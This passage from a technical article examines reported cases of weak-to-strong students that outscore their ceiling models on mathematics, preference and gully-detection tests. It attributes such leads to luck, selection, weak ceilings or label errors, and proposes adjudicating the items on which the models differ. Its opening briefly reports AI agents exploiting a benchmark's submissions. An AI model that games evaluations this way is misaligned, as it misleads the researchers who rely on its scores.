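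Researchers should fix the number of submissions in advance, although this helps less than one might expect. Choosing the best of 16 equally good runs instead of 100 reduces the amount luck adds to the top score by only about 30%. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed their agents' exploits only when it was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Researchers can also restrict what each submission reveals. In Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), a leaderboard changes a competitor's score only when a new entry is clearly better than that competitor's previous best, so small lucky gains provide no feedback. Researchers who ignore small improvements are in effect following the same rule, which may explain why heavy reuse of a test set is sometimes harmless.

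Researchers should report every run, including failures and repeated seeds. For the chosen method, the average over seeds is a fairer figure than the best seed's score. Readers can also use the full set of scores to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck, by comparing the spread of the scores with the spread expected from chance alone. When Hu and Tang shrank the winners' leads in this way, using only 16 test items, the average error fell from 5.0 points to 0.6.

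## Students that score above the ceiling

Even in a careful final test, a student may score above the ceiling because it is more accurate than a model trained on reference labels, or because of luck, a poor ceiling model or mistakes in the labels. Published experiments rarely rule out all three of these other explanations. The most direct check is to have trusted judges review the items on which the two models give different answers, which are usually a small part of the test.

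### Reported cases

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports PGRs above 1 on mathematics problems. In its main experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B. The supervisor solved each training question ten times, and the researchers kept a question only if one answer came up often enough. They trained the 70B student on the kept solutions. The student then solved the discarded questions in the same way, and the researchers added its consistent solutions to the training set for a fresh copy of the 70B model. They repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek models.

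| Models and test | Weak supervisor | Ceiling model | Student | PGR | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 1.21 | 15 questions |
| Llama 3, MATH (500 questions) | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 1.21 | 10 questions |
| DeepSeek, MATH (500 questions) | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.27 | 11 questions |

The remaining combination, DeepSeek on GSM8K, reached a PGR of 0.90.

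Le and colleagues trained reward models on six preference datasets, with models of 1 or 1.7 billion parameters supervising models of 8 billion. Their method adds a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. On the datasets they were trained on, these students scored 0.11 points above their ceiling models on average. They beat the ceiling models in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and model family, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and fell short in the other four, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Students trained without the penalty fell short of the ceiling models by 1.01 points on average.

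In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues used no weak supervisor, so PGR does not apply. A pretrained model searched for a set of labels in which it could predict each label from the others, subject to simple logical rules. For example, two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. The researchers then trained the model on these labels and compared it with copies trained on other labels.

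| Task | Test items | Trained on its own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference labels) |
| TruthfulQA, judging whether answers are true | 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference labels) |
| Alpaca, choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 933 | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

The self-trained model came close to the reference-trained model on the first two tasks and beat the human-trained one on Alpaca. The researchers write that they were very sceptical of these results at first. They reran the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and another model.

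*Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (Tousi, Farag and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that finds ephemeral gullies, which are temporary channels that rainstorms cut into farm fields. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, labelled more than 18,000 locations in Missouri. A latent class model combined these labels, and the classifier was trained on the combined labels. On about 500 test locations, the combined labels were right 64% of the time and the trained classifier 70%. The nearest thing to a ceiling model was the same classifier trained on an older database of gullies, which reached only 61%. PGR is not meaningful here because this "ceiling" model scored below the weak supervisor.

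### Chance and selection

Luck on the test questions could explain most of the leads in mathematics. Suppose that on 15% of the GSM8K questions, exactly one of the two Llama models is right. The standard error of the student's lead is then about 14 questions, almost as large as the lead.

The two-stage method was also tested with the DeepSeek models on the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems, from which the 500 come. The test compared 13 versions of the student, which differed in how consistent an answer had to be to be kept. Seven versions had a PGR above 1 on the 500 problems, but only three did on the full set. The version with the highest score on the 500 led the ceiling model by 2.2 points there and by 0.8 points on the full set. On the other 4,500 problems, its lead works out at about 0.6 points, or roughly one standard error.

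Choosing the best of 13 scores on a small test would produce this pattern. The paper instead attributes the lower PGRs to the weak supervisor, whose score fell from 11.4% on the small test to 9.3% on the full set. That change alone would have lowered the best version's PGR only from 1.27 to 1.21, but the PGR fell to 1.07. Another version led by 1.2 points on the full set, but that is a little over two standard errors, which is unremarkable for the best of 13.

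Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, training the same models on a different half of the data changed about 10% of their yes/no predictions. On a 500-item test, two equally good ceiling models that disagree on 10% of items would score at least 1.4 points apart about a third of the time.

Selection is a smaller concern in the reward-model study. Le and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty on one dataset's validation items, then used it for every other dataset and model. They also averaged each score over three training runs. But the 12 differences between student and ceiling scores vary widely. Their average is 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it gives no evidence that these students are generally better or worse than their ceiling models.

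### A ceiling model that could be better

One of those 12 results shows how low a "ceiling" can be. On test items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons between safer and less safe answers, the Llama student scored 91.4% and the ceiling model 89.3%. But when Le and colleagues trained the same 8B model on reference labels from RAIL, a different harmlessness dataset, it scored 96.5% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. Even the 1B model trained on RAIL scored 93.6%. The Qwen models show the same pattern.

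Training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels evidently did not get the best possible performance from the 8B model on this test. The labels may be noisy, or three passes through them may have been too many. Either problem would make it easy for a student to beat the ceiling model. A rival method that Le and colleagues tested beat this ceiling by 4.6 points with the Llama models, but fell 7 to 21 points short of the ceiling on each of the other five datasets.

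A ceiling model can also lack an improvement that the student received. Le and colleagues describe their penalty as part of the student's training, while the ceiling model simply trains on reference labels. They also found that stopping training early raised the ordinary Llama student's lead over the supervisor on HelpSteer3 from 1.7 to 2.5 points, although it made the Qwen student slightly worse. The ceiling model might also gain from the penalty or, in some cases, from early stopping. A fair comparison would apply the same changes to both models, as Burns and colleagues did when they computed a new ceiling after adding a training stage.

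In mathematics, scores depend on the form of the training text as well as on its answers. When the two-stage researchers trained and tested their models on bare answers instead of worked solutions, the ceiling model's GSM8K score fell from 80.4% to 30.9%. The student learned from another language model's solutions, which may be easier to learn from than a dataset's own. To separate the effects of style and correctness, researchers could train a second ceiling model on only those supervisor solutions whose final answers match the reference.

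Mistakes in the training labels most likely explain the low ceiling in the gully study. The older database came from Google Earth images taken at other times, so a gully in the database may be absent from the newer images. Tousi and colleagues therefore had soil and plant scientists label the test locations again. They later cited the poor result of training on the older labels as another reason to doubt those labels. That argument would be circular on its own, since a student can beat its ceiling for other reasons. But the new labels support it, because the older labels matched them on only 52% to 70% of locations, depending on how the researchers combined the scientists' votes.

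Label noise may also explain the Alpaca result, because the human-trained model learned from one person's judgement per item. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the kind of error matters as much as the number. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were as accurate as the model's own. The model did much worse when given these labels as examples than when given its own. A person's inconsistent mistakes may similarly do more harm than a model's consistent ones.

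### Mistakes shared with the test labels

A student can also outscore a better ceiling model by reproducing more of the errors in the test labels, as in the earlier case where a model similar to the weak supervisor produced those labels. In the reported preference cases, the ceiling models probably reproduce more of these errors than the students do, because they were trained on labels from the same source as the test labels.

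Wen and colleagues built a task in which the reference label always favoured whichever of two poems contained the word "sun". A model trained on its own labels did no better than guessing, because nothing it had learned about good poems suggested that rule. If the people who labelled Alpaca had similarly odd preferences, only the human-trained model should have benefited.

Preferences that people and pretrained models share are harder to rule out. If both favour longer answers, for example, a model that labels its own data could learn that preference more consistently than it would from one person's labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on labels from GPT-4o, and it scored 65.2% on Alpaca, about the same as with human labels. So the preferences that language models in general share with people do not seem enough to produce the lead.

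The judge can also introduce shared errors. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4. One was trained with a reward model built from self-generated labels, and the other with a reward model built from Anthropic's human labels. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 gave them similar average scores, with the first assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. All these models belong to the same family, so people would need to check the answers before treating equal scores as equal quality.

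### What weak supervision can add

Some students' leads over the ceiling could be real even when the ceiling model is well trained. Such a lead may come from knowledge that the weak supervisor has and the larger model lacks. Goel and colleagues allowed for this in their higher ceiling estimate, which gave a possible gain of 14.1 points instead of 11.2. They note that a student could therefore outscore a model trained on reference labels, so they reported the student's gain instead of PGR.

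Their averages give a rough idea of where such a lead could come from, assuming the higher estimate counts every item that either the ceiling model or the weak supervisor gets right.

| Ceiling model | Weak supervisor | Share of items | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 96% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 10% |

The student loses about 6 points to the ceiling model in the first two rows and gains a little over 2 in the last two. Only about 1.2 points of that gain come from items that the supervisor got right, and the supervisor could contribute at most about 3. Some of the 1.2 points may be luck, since the students also got right about 10% of the items that both the supervisor and the ceiling model got wrong. Knowledge from the supervisor could therefore explain a lead of a point or two, but only if the student loses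 much less elsewhere than these students did.

Weak labels can also help by being simpler than the truth. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, proved that a student can learn more from another model's labels than from the same number of true labels. They studied linear regression with more features than training examples, in which the student fits its labels exactly and keeps its coefficients as small as possible. When the features are uncorrelated, the coefficient it learns for feature *i* is, on average,

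$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}\,\beta_i$$

Here *β*<sub>*i*</sub> is the coefficient that generated the labels, *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the variance of the feature, and *τ* is a number that falls as the training set grows. The student learns 80% of a feature's coefficient if the feature's variance is 4*τ*, but only 20% if it is *τ*/4. In the second case, the missing 80% still affects the labels, where it acts like noise and disturbs the student's other coefficients.

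The best labels for this student therefore exaggerate the strongest features slightly and play down the weakest. Ildiz and colleagues also proved that leaving out sufficiently weak features is better than including them. A weak supervisor that never learned those features would leave them out of its labels. The student here reproduces the labels perfectly and still does better than it would with true labels, whereas many explanations of weak-to-strong training rely on the student avoiding its supervisor's mistakes.

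The proof shows that such labels exist, but not that ordinary weak models produce them. Ildiz and colleagues calculated the ideal labels from the true coefficients, which no real supervisor knows. They found that these labels reduce the student's error without changing how fast it falls as training data increase, so the absolute advantage shrinks with more data.

This kind of gain may disappear if the ceiling model is properly tuned. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance multiplied by the number of features per training example. With noise variance 1, 500 features and 1,000 examples, it is 0.5. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, a student with the same kind of penalty can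 never beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the student can do better by adding the regularisation the supervisor lacked.

Moniri and Hassani compared the student with its supervisor, but their supervisor is the same kind of linear model as the student and trains on noisy true labels. Given equally many labels, it could itself serve as the ceiling model. Their result then implies that a student's lead from this kind of regularisation disappears once researchers tune the ceiling model's penalty. They also found that a student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor. In that case, a fair ceiling model would use that same penalty.

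These explanations predict different results in follow-up tests.

| Source of the lead | New items labelled by the same source | Correct labels on the original items | Better training for the ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or selection | Lead shrinks or disappears | Lead may remain | No clear prediction |
| Badly trained ceiling model, or noise in its training labels | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears |
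| Student shares the reference's mistakes | Lead remains | Lead disappears or reverses | Lead shrinks but may remain |
| Supervisor's extra knowledge | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead may remain |
| Regularisation by weak labels | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears if the ceiling model gets suitable regularisation |

Researchers can run the first and third tests with labels they already have. The second needs a source of correct labels, but it needs fewer labels than one might expect.

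### Judging only the items on which the models differ

On a yes/no test, only the items on which two models differ affect the gap between their true accuracies, and exactly one of the models is right on each of those items. Let *d* be the share of items on which the student and the ceiling model differ, and *p* the share of those items on which the student is right. Then

$$a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{ceiling}} = dp - d(1-p) = d\,(2p - 1)$$

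The student is more accurate than the ceiling model if it is right on more than half of the items where they differ. This test does not use the reference labels, so researchers can apply it without knowing how many of those labels are wrong.

Suppose the student and the ceiling model give different answers on 240 of 2,000 test items, so *d* is 0.12. The reference label matches the student's answer on 90 of these items and the ceiling model's on 150. Measured against the reference labels, the student is 60 items, or 3.0 percentage points, behind the ceiling model.

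Trusted adjudicators now answer the 240 items without seeing the reference label or either model's answer. They agree with the student on 138 and with the ceiling model on 102. That makes *p* 0.575, and the student's true lead is 0.12 × 0.15, or 1.8 points. If the models were equally accurate, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √240, or about 15.5 items. The student's lead of 36 items is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, and the 95% interval for its true lead runs from about 0.3 to 3.3 points.

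The adjudicators reversed the result by checking 12% of the test. The 4.8-point change also means that the ceiling model repeated the reference's mistakes on 48 more items than the student did. Here the adjudicators check every item that can affect the comparison, whatever its reference label, whereas discrepant analysis would have missed some mistakes that affect a model's score.

A *z* of 2.3 is still modest evidence. If the student's true advantage is as large as this estimate, a new test with 240 differing items would give a significant result only about 64% of the time. About 350 differing items would raise this to 80%. Researchers should also choose the student and ceiling model before the adjudicators start, because selecting a student by its score favors students that scored well by luck, even when the labels are correct.

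With more than two possible answers, the student and the ceiling model can disagree and both be wrong, so adjudicators need to be able to reject both answers. The student's lead is the number of items that only the student got right minus the number that only the ceiling model got right, divided by the number of test items.

The adjudicated items can also help explain a student's real lead over the ceiling model. If the lead comes from the supervisor's extra knowledge, the student's wins should fall mostly on items the supervisor also answered correctly. If the ceiling model was poorly trained, many of the wins should fall on items the supervisor got wrong.

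### When the adjudicators are wrong

Random mistakes by adjudicators shrink the lead just as random reference errors do. At an error rate of 10%, a true lead of 1.8 points would appear as about 1.4.

If adjudicators cannot judge the items at all, they will agree with each model about 120 times, which is also the expected result if the models are equally good. Having two people judge each item independently helps distinguish these cases. Two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time should agree on 82% of the items, while two who are guessing should agree on about half.

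Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. Suppose the adjudicators repeat a share *s* of the reference's mistakes on the differing items, in both directions, and make no others. The lead they report is then a weighted average of the true lead and the measured one:

$$(1-s)\times 1.8 + s\times(-3.0)$$

If adjudicators repeat half of the mistakes, the student appears to be 0.6 points behind. The sign of the difference changes once *s* passes 0.375. High agreement between adjudicators does not rule out this error, since people who learned the same habit will agree with one another. Blinding does not help either, because someone who prefers longer answers will choose the longer one without knowing which model wrote it. Adjudicators therefore need different training from the original annotators, and preferably better evidence, such as more time, reference books or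 the ability to run a program. Using a language model related to the student or its supervisor as an adjudicator would create the same problem, but in the student's favour.

Adjudicators may be unable to settle some items. Suppose they leave 40 of the 240 items undecided and agree with the student on 115 of the rest and with the ceiling model on 85. Depending on how those 40 would turn out, the student could be anywhere from 0.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead.

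### Better than the ceiling model or better than the labels

A student that beats its ceiling model may still be less accurate than the reference labels. Researchers can test this with the same formula by replacing the ceiling model with the reference. The student is more accurate than the reference if it is right on more than half of the items where the two disagree. Adjudicating only those items gives a misleading figure for the student's accuracy but the correct difference in accuracy between the student and the reference, because on a yes/no test all other items affect both equally.

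Suppose the student in the example has a measured accuracy of 86%, so it disagrees with the reference on 280 items. If the adjudicators find the student right on 100 of these and the reference right on 180, the student is 4.0 points less accurate than the labels. The student is better than the model trained on such labels, but replacing the labels with its answers would make the benchmark worse.

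The gully study contains a real example. Judged by the scientists' labels, the student was right on 70% of locations, the classifier trained on the older database's labels was right on 61%, and those older labels were right on 69.7%. So the student was clearly more accurate than the classifier, but about as accurate as the older labels.

A student can also be more accurate than the reference labels without exceeding its ceiling. For example, the reference might be right on 80% of items, the student on 85% and the ceiling model on 90%. A model can be more accurate than its training labels when their errors are random enough to average out. Wen and colleagues found a related gap when models guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own labels reached 79.7%. The ceiling model, trained on the writers' self-reported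 gender, reached 80.5%.

### Applying the test to the reported cases

The full test requires each model's answer to each item. A reader who has only the overall scores can still estimate how many items separate the two models and how many wrong labels would erase the lead. The table assumes that on 15% of items, exactly one of the two models matches the reference. The scores in the last three rows are averages over three training runs.

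| Comparison | Lead, points | Lead, items | Standard errors | Items to adjudicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method, Llama on GSM8K | 1.1 | 15 | 1.1 | 200 |
| Two-stage method, DeepSeek on all 5,000 MATH problems | 0.8 | 39 | 1.4 | 750 |
| Le and colleagues, Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.1 | 26 | 1.9 | 180 |
| Le and colleagues, Qwen on Anthropic's helpfulness data | 2.5 | 58 | 3.1 | 350 |
| Wen and colleagues, Alpaca | 2.5 | 23 | 2.0 | 140 |

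Adjudication would probably change the mathematics results little. Land and Bikel flagged only 0.4% of items in their versions of GSM8K and MATH, which would be about five of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Correcting five labels could change the lead by at most ten questions, and by that much only if every error favoured the student. More test problems and training runs would help more, since the main doubts are about chance and selection.

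The student's lead on Anthropic's helpfulness data is harder to attribute to luck, although it is the largest of 12 results. The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, where Gemini rejected 18.4% of a random group of labels in the audit by Song and colleagues. If the models differ on 350 comparisons, the reference matches the student on about 204 and the ceiling model on 146. Correcting 29 more labels in the ceiling model's favour than in the student's would erase the lead. There could easily be that many errors, but they are more likely to favour the ceiling model, because it trained on labels from the same annotators. The student may well be better than its ceiling, but that ceiling is very easy to beat because it scored only 0.26 points above the weak supervisor.

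On Alpaca, the test labels would match the self-trained model on about 82 of the 140 differing items and the human-trained model on about 58. A net change of 12 labels would remove the lead. The reference is the majority vote of four people, which should contain fewer random slips than a single person's label but can keep any preference that most people share. Adjudicators would first need written criteria for judging which answer is more helpful and harmless. Even if they confirmed the lead, the human-trained model was trained on one person's judgements, and a ceiling model trained on majority votes might close the gap.

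The gully study comes closest to having run the test, because scientists relabelled every test location. Models with accuracies of 70% and 61% can differ on at most 69% of yes/no items, so the student's lead on 500 locations is at least 2.4 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the lead may depend on what counts as a gully. Each scientist rated eight images of a location, and Tousi and colleagues considered four ways of combining the ratings. They chose one that counts a location as free of gullies only if every scientist was certain that every image showed none. They preferred it partly because it agreed best with the older database and partly because missing a gully is worse than a false alarm. Choosing it for its agreement with the database favours, if anything, the classifier trained on that database, which makes the student's lead more convincing.
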